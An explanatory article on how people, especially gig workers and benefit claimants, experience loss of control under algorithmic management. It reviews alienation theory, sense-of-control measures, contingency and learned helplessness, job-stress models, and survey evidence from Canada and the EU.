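# Perceived loss of agency under pervasive algorithmic decision-making

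## What does it mean to feel a loss of agency, and how is it measured?

Perceived loss of agency under algorithmic decision-making is the belief, among people whose work, income or legal standing depends on the output of software, that they have little influence over what happens to them. Companies use software to assign shifts, score workers and suspend accounts. Governments use it to calculate benefits and select claimants for fraud investigation. Sociologists, psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have studied how people experience having and losing control, and catalogues of artificial intelligence risks also include the subject. Researchers ask whether people subject to these decisions feel less in control of their lives, and whether the cause is the software or something that often comes with it, such as low pay or a harsh policy.

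A ride-hailing driver might open the app one morning and find an automatic message that their account is inactive because their average customer rating has fallen too low. The message carries no person's name, only a link to a help form. *Über-Alienated*, a study of Canadian platform workers (people who get their jobs through an online intermediary such as Uber) by Glavin, Bierman and Schieman, describes how rideshare drivers face automatic temporary dismissal when their rating drops below a set threshold, and how some hand out bottled water and snacks to stay above it.

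*Agency* is a person's actual capacity to form aims and affect what happens to them. The driver's agency depends on facts such as whether anyone reads the help form and whether there is a rival platform in the city. *Sense of control* is a person's belief that their own actions affect what happens to them, and it can be wrong in either direction. One driver gives up on an appeal that would have succeeded, while another spends a week of evenings on a form that has no effect. Feelings about the situation are separate from both agency and sense of control. Two drivers may be equally convinced that nothing will bring the account back, but the one with rent due on Friday may be frightened and the one with a salaried day job unconcerned.

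Two further terms come from survey research. *Powerlessness*, as survey scales measure it, is a low sense of control over one's life. Glavin and colleagues describe it as a perceived disconnect between what people do and what happens to them. *Job autonomy* is much narrower, covering how far workers can decide the order, method and pace of their tasks. A nurse on a ward with rigid routines may have little job autonomy but a strong sense of control over life in general.

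### Automated decisions and algorithmic management

An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or largely by itself. Some systems use machine learning, which the phrase tends to suggest, and derive their criteria from past data. A model might, for example, estimate from thousands of earlier cases how likely an account is to be fraudulent. Many other systems, including the one that suspended the driver, don't use machine learning. If the platform's minimum is 4.6 stars, the software averages the driver's recent ratings and switches the account off when the result is 4.59. The software does only this arithmetic, using customers' judgements and a cut-off that someone at the company picked.

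A company can publish a threshold rule in one sentence, and a driver who knows the rule can track the number it uses and try to raise it. With a learned model, even the company's own staff may struggle to explain why one account scored worse than another. But a simple rule that the company never discloses is just as opaque to the driver, so a more sophisticated system is not necessarily more disempowering.

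*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to do managers' work, such as scheduling, instructing, rating and dismissing. It includes *algorithmic direction*, where software tells workers what to do, when and how fast, and *algorithmic evaluation*, where software scores, rewards or penalises them. In a courier app, supplying the next address is direction, while applying the rating threshold is evaluation. Platforms often combine both with heavy surveillance. Glavin and colleagues describe freelancing sites that record workers' screens and keystrokes, and platform software that uses such monitoring data to automate decisions about pay and retention.

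### From Marx's alienation to Seeman's powerlessness

The idea that the organisation of work can take something away from the worker is much older than software. Karl Marx developed it in the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, first published in 1932. He started from what he called an economic fact, that workers grow poorer the more wealth they produce, and inferred that the product stands opposed to the worker as an independent power. In the passage known as *Estranged Labour*, he compared this with religion, in which people keep less in themselves the more they put into God. He said the same of the work itself, writing that the worker's activity "belongs to another, it is a loss of his self". Estrangement from the product and from oneself, he argued, leads to estrangement from other people.

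*Alienation*, in the Marxist tradition, is estrangement from one's work, oneself or other people. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* distinguishes subjective alienation, which people feel, from objective alienation, which can exist whether or not they feel it. Marx's argument was mainly about the objective kind. It concerns who controls production, so finding that workers are happy would not refute it. This makes objective alienation hard to measure with a questionnaire.

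Melvin Seeman (1959), in *On The Meaning of Alienation*, set out to make the concept usable in empirical research. Seeman, a sociologist, sorted the ways earlier writers had used the word into five meanings:

- powerlessness
- meaninglessness
- normlessness
- isolation
- self-estrangement

Seeman tried to define each form of alienation in a way that researchers could work with. This worked best for powerlessness, because people can report whether they think their actions make a difference, and their reports correspond reasonably well to Marx's picture of a worker cut off from the results of their own effort. People can also report loneliness, which Seeman later treated as a central component of isolation. Glavin and colleagues complain that researchers after Seeman concentrated on powerlessness and neglected isolation, though Marx had included separation from others in his account, so they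 measure both. Much of the research stopped using the word "alienation", but Seeman observed in *Empirical alienation studies* that many formulations that never mention it still run parallel to the classical interest in it.

Researchers moved to surveys, but a powerlessness score is only evidence of what people believe. It doesn't show whether they are right or what technology does to them. Early researchers had no settled view of technology's effects. According to *Measuring Detachment and Discontent*, a history of postwar alienation research, the sociologist Robert Blauner concluded that industrial production caused powerlessness by breaking work into fragments, but he expected full automation to give workers their control back.

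### Survey measures: mastery and job autonomy

Leonard Pearlin and Carmi Schooler introduced the mastery scale, a widely used measure of sense of control, in 1978. Its seven statements, which Carnegie Mellon University reproduces in *Pearlin Mastery Scale*, include "I have little control over the things that happen to me." Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Five of the statements express helplessness, so researchers reverse those scores before adding up the total; a respondent who strongly agrees with the statement above gets 1 point for it. Totals run from 7 to 28. A high total means that a person sees their life chances as under personal control "rather than fatalistically ruled", as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health puts it, and a low total indicates powerlessness.

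A longer version, listed on the research-tools site SPARQtools, splits the items into personal mastery, which is confidence in one's own ability to get things done, and perceived constraints, which covers obstacles, including whether other people determine most of what the respondent can do. The split is useful here because a suspended driver might stay fully confident in their own abilities and still feel blocked, and a single total would not show that difference.

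None of the statements mentions work or software, and this is the main limitation for present purposes. The scale also has no time frame and no reference period, as Carnegie Mellon University notes. A driver who lost an account yesterday and a driver whose marriage is failing can tick identical boxes. Many things move the score. Drewelies and colleagues (2017) found perceived control fairly stable in midlife and then falling, from the age of 70, by about a quarter of a standard deviation per decade. Illness and difficulty with everyday functioning went with considerably lower scores, and less loneliness went with higher ones. (Less social support went with *stronger* perceived control, which surprised them.)

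A low mastery score does not show what caused it. To attribute any of it to an algorithm, researchers have to compare people who live under the system with similar people who don't, or follow the same people before and after it arrives, and then account for everything else that differs. The obvious difference is money, and Glavin and colleagues checked whether financial strain explained the greater powerlessness they found among Canadian platform workers.

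A general score can also mislead in the other direction, because people may feel in control of their families and health but helpless in front of one app, and the average will hide this. Researchers disagree about whether trouble at work spreads into a person's general outlook. *On the Personal Consequences of Alienation in Work* (Seeman, 1967) tested the idea on a random sample of working men in a Swedish community and found little support for it. Men whose work was not intrinsically rewarding were not notably more powerless in general, and Seeman did not think faulty method explained the result. Yet the later studies that Glavin and colleagues cite do connect general powerlessness with closely supervised jobs that leave little discretion. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because dull work is different from closely controlled work, and algorithmic management is a form of close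 control. Still, Seeman's result is a good reason not to assume that frustration with an app at work makes people feel powerless in general.

Job-autonomy questions are closer to the suspected cause. Workforce surveys typically ask workers whether they can choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. If answers to the speed question worsen after a warehouse installs software that sets the pace, but hold steady in a comparable warehouse without it, that is fairly direct evidence that installing the software reduced workers' sense of control over their speed. The answers alone cannot show whether the software itself or the manager who configured it was responsible, or whether a human supervisor setting the same pace with a stopwatch would have had the same effect.

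Survey results also depend heavily on which decisions the questionnaire covers. Platform drivers choose their own hours, so a survey that asked only about hours would record a great deal of freedom. But Glavin and colleagues point out that drivers often learn a trip's destination only after accepting it, so their choice between trips is poorly informed. A measure of job autonomy is also irrelevant to someone whose housing benefit has stopped after an automated check.

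### Laboratory measures

Psychologists use *sense of agency* to mean the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. It is more momentary than a sense of control. People normally have it when they press a switch and see the light come on. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* distinguishes this experience from actually causing an event, since people sometimes feel they caused things they did not, or cause things without feeling that they did.

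The simple way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how far they caused an event. In most everyday cases that question sounds absurd, so experimenters have looked for an indirect sign. The best known is *intentional binding*. In the classic experiment, a participant watches a rotating clock hand and presses a key, and a tone sounds 250 milliseconds later. The participant then reports where the hand was at the press or at the tone. Compared with trials that contain only a press or only a tone, people place the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier, so the perceived gap between them shrinks. This shrinkage is absent when an apparatus moves the participant's finger, so researchers interpret it as a sign that the person acted.

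*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 75 published studies and found a modest effect on when people perceive an action and a large effect on when they perceive its outcome. Both effects depended on how voluntary the action was. The outcome effect also varied with how pleasant the outcome was and how long it took to arrive, so a change in binding does not always mean a change in felt agency. Some researchers have deeper doubts about the measure. One set of experiments found no difference in binding between voluntary and passive movements, and several studies have found no correlation between binding and the agency people report when asked directly.

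An early application to automation supported the measure. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested thirteen people with no particular flying expertise on an aircraft simulator. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the participant had to choose a new heading, dial it in and engage it. In other blocks of trials, the autopilot made the choice, made the choice and dialled it in, or carried out the whole manoeuvre while the participant watched. Participants estimated the delay between engagement and the message reporting success or failure. The more the autopilot did, the lower participants rated their own part in the outcome. The same delays also seemed longer, except at the shortest delay of 750 milliseconds. Within each person, the delay estimates and ratings were closely related, with a mean correlation of −0.84, though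 each person contributed only four data points.

Time estimates and ratings of agency can disagree, so a study that collects only time estimates can miss an effect of choice that appears in ratings. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied people who give a computer an instruction that it then carries out. In their second experiment, 47 participants played an online game. They pressed an arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to win or lose points. In a comparison condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. Participants' time estimates showed binding between the key press and the voice, but no significant binding between the voice and the character's movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction. In their ratings,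 however, participants mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly that they had not when the computer had chosen it.

Experiments like these have a major advantage over surveys: the experimenter sets the level of automation, so if the feeling changes, the automation is the likely reason. But they cover a narrow range of cases, because every participant is an operator who acts and sees a result within seconds. The suspended driver took no action that could bind to the message, and delay estimates can't measure the loss of a month's income and perhaps some confidence about next month's.

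### The risk repository's definition

The AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks, lists "Loss of human agency and autonomy" as subdomain 5.2. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the category as covering both people who delegate key decisions to AI systems and AI systems "making decisions that diminish human control and autonomy". The results can include people "feeling disempowered", losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

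That category is broad. It includes both a person who hands meal planning over to an assistant and a person whose benefits stop without warning, who never had a say in the decision. It also covers a loss of either the feeling of agency or the capacity for it, so it includes someone who feels disempowered while keeping every real option and someone who has lost real options without noticing. This breadth is reasonable for a catalogue of possible harms, but it is a problem for measurement because a mastery score reflects the feeling and provides little information about the capacity. The category's inclusion in the database shows that writers on AI risk take the harm seriously, but not how often it happens. The category applies to AI systems, so it is debatable whether it covers the driver's suspension, which involved only one average and one comparison.

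## How can automated decisions weaken a person's sense of control?

Psychologists who study how people learn about cause and effect define control by comparing what happens when a person acts with what happens when they don't. A driver who hands out bottled water to protect a rating, for example, can tell whether it helps only by comparing trips with water to trips without it. If an automated system makes the difference close to zero, or prevents the driver from seeing it, the driver has little reason to believe that their actions matter.

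### Contingency

The *contingency* between an action and an outcome is the difference that the action makes to the outcome's probability. Researchers write it as ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome without the action)

Values run from −1 to +1. At zero, the outcome is equally likely whether or not the person acts, so the action gives no control over it. A negative value still allows control, because the person can make the outcome more likely by not acting.

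Suppose a courier wants a full day's work. She gets it nine times in ten when she logs on before eight, and three times in ten when she logs on later. The difference, ΔP, is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so starting early greatly improves her chances. If business picks up and she gets a full day nine times in ten no matter when she logs on, she succeeds as often as before when she starts early, but starting early no longer improves her chances, and ΔP is zero.

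*Context and Time in Causal Learning* (Msetfi, Wade and Murphy, 2013) describes an experiment with 25 contingencies in which participants' causal ratings correlated at 0.97 with ΔP, the difference a cause makes to the probability of an outcome. In *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* (Penton, Wang and colleagues, 2022), participants steered a cursor up a drawn snake while the computer occasionally froze the cursor or moved it by itself. As these interruptions grew from 10% to 40% of the trial, people rated their control lower, even after the researchers accounted for how well participants thought they had performed. A new group of participants showed the same effect.

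An automated system can interfere with this learning in several ways, one of which is changing its rules without notice. Suppose that in odd weeks the courier has a 0.9 probability of getting a full day's work if she starts early and 0.3 if she starts late, and that in even weeks the probabilities are reversed. Her choice makes a large difference in any single week. But if she starts early equally often in both kinds of week, she will find over the month that she got a full day's work after 60% of early starts and 60% of late ones. She will calculate a ΔP of zero and conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that her start time doesn't matter.

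Secrecy can make ΔP impossible to learn even when the rule never changes. A courier who accepts every job because she suspects a penalty for refusing never sees what follows a refusal, so she has no data for half of the formula. *Algorithms as work designers* (Parent-Rocheleau and Parker, 2021), a review of research on algorithmic management, cites a similar case from a study of food couriers. They felt obliged to follow the app's prompts to work, even in bad weather, mainly because they didn't know how much compliance affected their scores or future jobs.

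Delay also weakens the sense of control. In an experiment that Msetfi and colleagues describe, the outcome depended strongly on the action (ΔP = 0.75), but a two-second gap between them lowered causal ratings, and with gaps of more than four seconds people perceived no causal link. These times don't apply directly to a driver who may wait days for a rating. People tolerate a delay better when they have a reason to expect it, as when a grenade is fired at a target miles away.

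People don't always feel powerless when ΔP is low. Most people sometimes see a causal link even when ΔP is zero, a bias that *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* treats as a by-product of ordinary learning. A driver may credit the bottled water for a rating that would have been the same without it. The driver then feels more in control than they are, at least until they are suspended.

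### An illustration with ratings

In a hypothetical case, a driver has 100 ratings averaging 4.70, a total of 470 stars, and the platform suspends anyone whose average falls below 4.60. One new one-star rating lowers the average to 471 ÷ 101, or 4.66. A second lowers it to 4.63, and a third to 473 ÷ 103, or 4.59, at which point the software suspends the account.

The result is the same whether the driver was rude three times or three passengers were annoyed about a road closure, a high fare and a late flight. Two five-star ratings would lift the average back to 4.60, but the driver can't get new ratings while suspended.

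Suppose that careful service raises a driver's chance of keeping their account through a given month from 94% to 96%. Nobody drives for enough months to detect a difference that small (ΔP = 0.02) from their own experience. The rule may be public and consistent, but its input comes from other people, and it is difficult to work out who is responsible for an outcome even in simple settings. In *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting*, participants correctly identified who controlled the situation only 59.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

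Over a longer period, the driver's conduct may matter more. A driver with 100 ratings averaging 4.90 could receive eight one-star ratings in a row and stay above the cut-off. If good service reliably produces a higher average, it protects drivers against bad luck, but a new driver has not had time to build up that protection.

### Learned helplessness

Contingency explains why someone might feel powerless over one outcome. The theory of *learned helplessness* explains why they might then fail to act in a new situation where action would work. The theory began in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers found by accident that dogs given a series of unavoidable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks by jumping a low barrier, which other dogs easily learned to do.

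In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier set out to separate the effect of electric shocks from the effect of having no control over them. One group of dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with one from the first and received identical shocks, but could do nothing to end them. A third group received no shocks. Later, when all the dogs could escape shocks, only those that had lacked control failed to do so. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that a shock was equally likely to end whatever they did, and expected the same in future. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, described motivational, cognitive and emotional effects of lacking control.

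The theory of learned helplessness predicts that a worker whose appeals against automated decisions keep failing for no visible reason will eventually stop appealing, even in cases they could win. However, giving up is not enough to establish learned helplessness, because the worker may have correctly concluded that nobody reads the appeals.

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation of learned helplessness, and they now hold that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events and that animals learn control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the evidence, mostly from rats that could end tail shocks by turning a wheel. When researchers switched off part of the prefrontal cortex during the shocks, the rats still learned to turn the wheel, but afterwards they did as badly as rats whose wheel had no effect. When researchers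 activated the same area in rats that had no control, those rats later escaped normally. The protection came from the brain's detection of control, whether or not the rats actually had it.

In the original theory, the damage comes from learning that your actions don't affect a system's decisions. In the revised theory, a run of suspensions or stopped payments could make a person passive even if they haven't learned this, unless they have found that they can do something about such decisions. One early success in overturning a decision might therefore protect someone through several later failures. Rats that had experienced control were still protected against the effects of uncontrollable shocks eight weeks later.

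The findings in rats may not apply to drivers. Baratta and colleagues found no protective effect of control in female rats, which learned to use the wheel as well as males but relied on a different brain circuit, and they describe their extension to human therapy as speculative. The passivity lasted only two or three days. Some researchers also dispute its cause. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype* cites evidence that the shocks may cause harm because they are unpredictable, not because they are uncontrollable. This difference matters for automated decisions because publishing a rule can make a decision predictable without giving anyone influence over it.

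### The demand-control model

Research on job stress starts from the content of the work. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, argued that earlier studies had reached contradictory results because they looked either at how much a job demands or at how much freedom it allows, and rarely at both. By *demands* he meant pressures such as workload, lack of time and conflicting requests. *Decision latitude* is a worker's potential control over their tasks and conduct during the day. He measured it with questions about both decision-making and the use of skill, so it is somewhat broader than job autonomy. Combining the two gives four kinds of job:

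| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Low decision latitude** | Passive | High strain |
| **High decision latitude** | Low strain | Active |

Karasek predicted that mental strain rises as job demands exceed decision latitude. He also predicted that active jobs lead people to develop new patterns of behaviour at work and outside it, while passive jobs reduce general activity and problem-solving. He related the effect of passive jobs to research on learned helplessness.

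Warehouse software that raises the pace and also fixes the order of tasks would push a job towards high strain. Software that takes over a planner's decisions without adding work would make the job passive, and a survey that measured only stress could miss the change. In the model, low control is a cause of strain, so the model does not directly predict a lower sense of control over life in general. The claim that passive work affects behaviour outside the job is also hard to reconcile with Seeman's Swedish study, in which unrewarding work was associated with little additional powerlessness.

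Karasek found support for the strain prediction in national surveys of working men in Sweden and the United States, but later research has been inconsistent, according to *Karasek's (1979) job demands-control model* (2010). In the American data, demands and latitude were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. Karasek inferred that employers could give workers more latitude without reducing output. If he was right, a company could keep its software's hourly target and let workers decide how to meet it.

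### Self-determination theory

*Self-determination theory* explains motivation through three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with other people). *Understanding and shaping the future of work with self-determination theory* (Gagné, Parker and colleagues, 2022) cites pooled evidence that workers whose needs are met perform better, burn out less and are less inclined to quit.

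In this theory, as Parent-Rocheleau and Parker explain it, people have autonomy when they feel that they freely choose an activity and do it for reasons they value. A courier who picks every route but rides only to reach a bonus has plenty of job autonomy but perhaps little autonomy in this sense. The theory predicts that software will harm motivation when it ties rewards tightly to measured targets, gives feedback that workers can't use to improve, or cuts them off from colleagues.

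Self-determination theory and the contingency account predict different effects of bonuses. A bonus of £20 for every ten deliveries has a clear rule and a high ΔP, so under the contingency account it should strengthen a courier's belief that more effort brings more pay. Self-determination theory predicts that the same bonus can make the work feel less self-chosen. A courier could experience both effects, so a study that measured only one would be incomplete.

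The theory doesn't imply that software is harmful in itself. Gagné (2023) surveyed more than 600 gig workers for *How and why does algorithmic management influence gig-worker motivation?* and reported that algorithmic management does not "in and of itself" influence their motivational experiences.

### Six management functions

"Algorithmic management" covers many practices, which may have different effects. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker divide it into six functions that algorithms can perform: monitoring, goal setting, performance management, scheduling, compensation and job termination.

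Monitoring collects the data that many other automated decisions depend on. Workers may concentrate on what the system measures and neglect the rest, which narrows their choice of methods. Some call centres use software that analyses the emotion in an agent's voice and gives instant instructions about how to sound, so the agent no longer has to judge the customer's mood. Explaining the monitoring beforehand can prevent some of the damage to workers' sense of control, according to one analysis that Parent-Rocheleau and Parker cite.

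Goal setting includes assigning tasks and setting targets. In one example, a hotel system sent housekeepers to rooms according to guests' arrival times. The housekeepers could no longer organise their own day, and they zigzagged between floors with heavy equipment. The delivery company UPS, by contrast, let its drivers decide each morning whether to use its routing software, and asked them to put their own judgement first when they disagreed with a route.

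Of the automated functions, performance management has the most evidence of benefits. Simple metrics can make an employer's expectations clearer, though many gig workers find automated feedback unfair, opaque or irrelevant. Some London bus drivers came to accept a system that scored their driving because it allowed for the state of the road and the bus's suspension. Those adjustments removed influences the drivers could not control, so the score depended more on how they drove.

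Scheduling software can exclude workers from decisions about their hours, or leave them formally free to choose but put them at a disadvantage if they ignore the app's prompts. Nurses can't do each other favours if they can't alter an automated rota, but a system that made swapping shifts easy improved the atmosphere in nursing teams and reduced conflict.

Automated pay decisions threaten workers' sense of control partly because performance pay steers their effort towards whatever earns money, and partly because workers can't follow the calculations. Workers who don't know why their pay fell can't know what to do differently. Gig workers have protested against sudden, unexplained drops in earnings.

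Automated termination often begins with a warning about low ratings, which gives the worker some time to respond. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker write that the effect on autonomy is consistently negative across all six functions, but for termination their summary of the evidence lists only job insecurity. Insecurity could lower a person's sense of control, because dismissal threatens income and housing, but it is different from losing discretion over one's tasks.

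They argue that these effects are not inevitable and that transparency, fairness and workers' influence over the system can change them. They admit that the evidence for this is limited and that they extrapolated much of it from other fields.

### When automated rules increase control

Human managers can also be opaque and inconsistent. Suppose a supervisor is supposed to give Saturday shifts to whoever asks by Wednesday but usually gives them to friends. Workers who ask by the deadline get a shift 50% of the time, and those who don't ask get one 40% of the time, so ΔP, the difference between the two rates, is 0.1. If software then applies the Wednesday rule to everyone and the rates become 95% and 5%, ΔP rises to 0.9. The software gives everyone except the supervisor's friends more control than the supervisor did.

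Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design*, expect algorithmic management to reduce job autonomy and transparency, but also to remove some of the obstacles and uncertainty that make work stressful. According to *Algorithmic management and employee innovation*, it can also make task allocation fairer.

A clear rule gives people control only if it depends on something they can change. Software that allocates shifts by length of service is predictable, but nothing a new employee does this week will affect the result. A supervisor, even a biased one, may listen to an employee who explains that they need Saturday's pay for the rent. Arguing therefore has its own ΔP (the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome), which an automated system with no working appeal reduces to zero. People may also resent losing the hearing itself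 because it matters to procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision was reached. For benefit claimants, an appeal may work well but require so much time and paperwork, a form of administrative burden, that few people ever learn what it could achieve.

People can also have control over one decision but not over others. *Taylorism on steroids or enabling autonomy?*, a systematic review, describes platforms as both restricting and enabling autonomy. They let workers choose when and where to work, but monitor them closely. Workers have less of this freedom the more they depend on income from the platform. A student who drives occasionally in the evenings can ignore a prompt to work on Friday night, while someone who lives on the earnings may have to follow it.

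## Do gig workers feel powerless, and is the algorithm the cause?

Gig workers report feeling more powerless than other workers, at least in Canada, where researchers asked both groups the same questions in two separate surveys. The evidence that algorithms are the cause is much weaker. The Canadian researchers measured powerlessness but not algorithmic control. Most researchers who did measure algorithmic control asked about stress, exhaustion or job satisfaction rather than powerlessness.

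### The Canadian surveys

In *Über-Alienated*, Glavin and colleagues analysed answers from 2,460 working Canadians in September 2019 and another 2,469 in March 2020, just as pandemic closures began. Respondents rated four statements from the mastery scale, including "Sometimes you feel that you are being pushed around in life." The researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 4, with 4 the most powerless.

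Respondents counted as platform workers if they answered yes to a single question about whether they ever did paid freelance work through an app-based company "like Uber, Lyft, Airbnb, UpWork, Task Rabbit or Skip the Dishes". About 12% of the first sample (roughly 290 people) and 13.5% of the second (roughly 330) said yes.

Platform workers averaged about 2.5 on feeling helpless in both surveys, the midpoint between disagreeing and agreeing. Other workers averaged about 2.2, slightly on the disagreeing side. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations in September and 0.43 in March, about two and a half times the gap between people with and without a university degree.

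Platform workers also differed from other workers in ways unrelated to software. They were younger, more likely to belong to a visible minority, and more likely to have trouble paying their bills. The researchers therefore used regression to compare them with otherwise similar people. They first adjusted for job and background, including occupation, hours, age and household income. They then added financial strain, measured with three questions about paying bills, affording necessities and having money left at the end of the month.

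| Gap in powerlessness score (platform workers minus others) | September 2019 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.315 points (0.42 SD) | 0.312 points (0.43 SD) |
| Adjusted for job and background | 0.252 points (0.34 SD) | 0.223 points (0.31 SD) |
| Adjusted for financial strain as well | 0.162 points (0.22 SD) | 0.142 points (0.20 SD) |

About half of the original gap remains after all the adjustments. The remaining difference of 0.162 points is small. It is equivalent to a platform worker answering one of the four statements about two-thirds of a step more helplessly than a comparable worker, and the other three the same. But the difference was nearly the same size in two independent samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

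These figures come from the study's preprint. In the published version, Glavin and colleagues say that financial strain does not fully explain the gap, and that ride-hailing work is more strongly associated with powerlessness and isolation than online crowdwork is.

The researchers interpret the results as a consequence of algorithmic control, but they asked no questions about it. Airbnb hosts, couriers who follow an app's route all day and people who drive one Saturday a month all count as platform workers. Platform workers also tend to lack a permanent contract, a predictable income and regular colleagues, and lacking any of these could make a person feel less in control. The researchers acknowledge that people who already feel powerless may be more likely to take up this kind of work.

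Their results on loneliness are a reason to take these alternatives seriously. Platform workers were also lonelier, by about half a standard deviation before adjustment and a quarter afterwards. This gap is at least as large as the one in powerlessness, and software's control over tasks doesn't obviously explain it, since someone who drove alone all day for a human dispatcher would also have no colleagues to talk to.

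Ride-hailing apps dispatch drivers minute by minute, but drivers also differ from crowdworkers in many other ways, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. Wood, Martindale and Burchell (2025), in *Beyond the ‘Gig Economy’*, found that remote platform workers had significantly better pay, more flexibility, more influence over how they did the job, less pain and less insecurity than local platform workers. Drivers might feel more powerless than online freelancers because of the dispatch software, or because they earn less and are in more pain.

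Wood and colleagues also found that local workers were less physically isolated, whereas the Canadian drivers were lonelier. Both findings can be true, because a driver may have twenty passengers in a day and treat every conversation as part of earning a rating.

### Money as a rival explanation

Two members of the Canadian team later published results that point more strongly to money. In *Dependency and Hardship in the Gig Economy*, Glavin and Schieman (2022) studied psychological distress in two nationally representative samples. Workers who depended on a platform were more distressed than people who did platform work on the side, wage workers and the traditional self-employed. Financial strain explained about 50% of their extra distress, while work conditions explained little. Financial strain also worsened the distress associated with dependent platform work.

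This is evidence against blaming the algorithm, but not decisive evidence. Distress is a different outcome from powerlessness, and money worries may affect distress more directly. "Work conditions" also covers much more than algorithmic control.

Adjusting for financial strain is also hard to interpret, because strain can come before platform work or result from it. If a courier has large debts, feels that life is out of control, and signs up with a delivery app because no one else will hire him, his strain came first, and the researchers are right to subtract its effect. But if another courier was managing well until the app's pricing algorithm cut her rate per delivery by a fifth, her strain is a consequence of an automated decision, and subtracting it removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Glavin and colleagues discuss both possibilities, but a survey that questions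 each person once can't tell them apart. The adjusted gap of about 0.2 standard deviations could therefore be too small, or it could be too large if platform workers have other troubles, such as poor health, that the adjustments missed.

Even in the second courier's case, it isn't clear that the algorithm is to blame. If the company had decided to cut its labour costs by a fifth, it could have told a human manager to lower the rates, and the courier would have been just as short of money.

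Work can also disrupt the rest of a person's life. In McMaster University's *Gig workers are experiencing high levels of loneliness and stress*, Glavin names financial hardship and work-family conflict as the two main reasons for gig workers' poor mental health. Customers want rides and meals when parents want to be at home, and that would be true whether a person or an algorithm assigned the work. Van Doorn (2024) argues in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* for studying the support structures and dependencies in workers' lives alongside the platform itself. A partner's salary, for example, can soften the effect of a suspension.

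The problems that affect gig workers most seem to depend on how much they rely on the income. *When Autonomy Is Not Enough*, Berlin International's summary of a study by Koç and Hynes, reports that autonomy can reduce stress and exhaustion among platform workers and that digital surveillance increases them. But for workers who live on their platform earnings, the pressure to earn outweighs the freedom to choose tasks. *Precarious employment and its relation to mental well-being in the gig economy* also reports that low autonomy was more strongly linked to poor well-being among people who did gig work as a supplement than among those who did it as their main job. In the main-job group, low social support explained the link between precarious employment and poor well-being.

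This is surprising, since a part-timer can more easily ignore the app. Perhaps people with secure finances notice a lack of autonomy because they have no more urgent worries. If so, studies of only the most dependent workers could underestimate the effect of control, because worry about money would mask it.

### Worry about ratings

Interviews connect workers' feelings to the software more directly. In *Platform Precarity*, Wood and Lehdonvirta (2021) used 81 interviews and participant observation to describe what they call *algorithmic insecurity*. They mean the vulnerability and fear that come from working in an unstable, opaque environment, where platforms turn customers' ratings into scores and use algorithms to amplify the scores' consequences.

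A bad rating on a platform differs from an ordinary bad reference because the algorithm can amplify it. Suppose a freelance translator with ten five-star ratings gets a one-star rating. Her average falls from 5.00 to 51 ÷ 11, or 4.64. A client reading her reviews might see ten happy customers and one unreasonable one. But if the platform sorts search results by average rating, she may drop below dozens of rivals, and the next client will never see her reviews. *Are tech companies ‘algorithmically amplifying’ insecurity in the gig economy?*, from the University of Bristol Business School, describes this fear in a related study. In 70 interviews with remote gig workers, researchers heard continual worry that one bad rating from an unfair client could end a person's livelihood. The school also cites surveys in which over 60% of gig workers worried about unfair feedback affecting their future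 income.

Many of these workers responded by working without pay. Some kept making free revisions, and others cancelled the contract and gave the client the finished work to avoid a harmful rating.

The work some people do to protect their ratings complicates the claim that ratings make them feel powerless. A translator who does two days' unpaid work to protect her score must believe that her actions affect it, so by definition she has some sense of control. Her situation is insecure and arguably exploitative, but her answers to the mastery scale might not show that. A worker who has stopped trying, because even free revisions didn't prevent a bad rating, fits the description of powerlessness better.

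Interviews can show how a worker reasons about a rating system, but not how many workers reason that way or whether they would fear human gatekeepers less. Freelancers have always worried about losing an important client. Wood and Lehdonvirta used the interviews to build a model for later testing, and found what they describe as tentative support in European survey data.

### How many platform workers are under close control?

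The best recent figures on exposure come from *Algorithmic control* (2026) by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority collected almost 4,000 responses from online platform workers in 15 member states. The respondents included software developers, online teachers and people who do small data tasks, but not drivers or couriers. About 78% said that a platform tracked their time, 67% that it monitored their communications, and 53% that it recorded their screens or keystrokes.

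Eurofound sorted the respondents into four groups:

- **Comprehensive control (43%)** combines heavy surveillance with rankings and points, little choice of tasks, and penalties for poor performance.
- **Gamified assignment (almost a third)** has moderate surveillance, but strong competition for rankings and limited choice of tasks.
- **Freelance surveillance (14%)** lets workers choose their tasks and then monitors them closely.
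- **Low control (14%)** resembles traditional freelancing, with the platform acting mainly as a marketplace.

These are measures of exposure, and they don't show how anyone feels.

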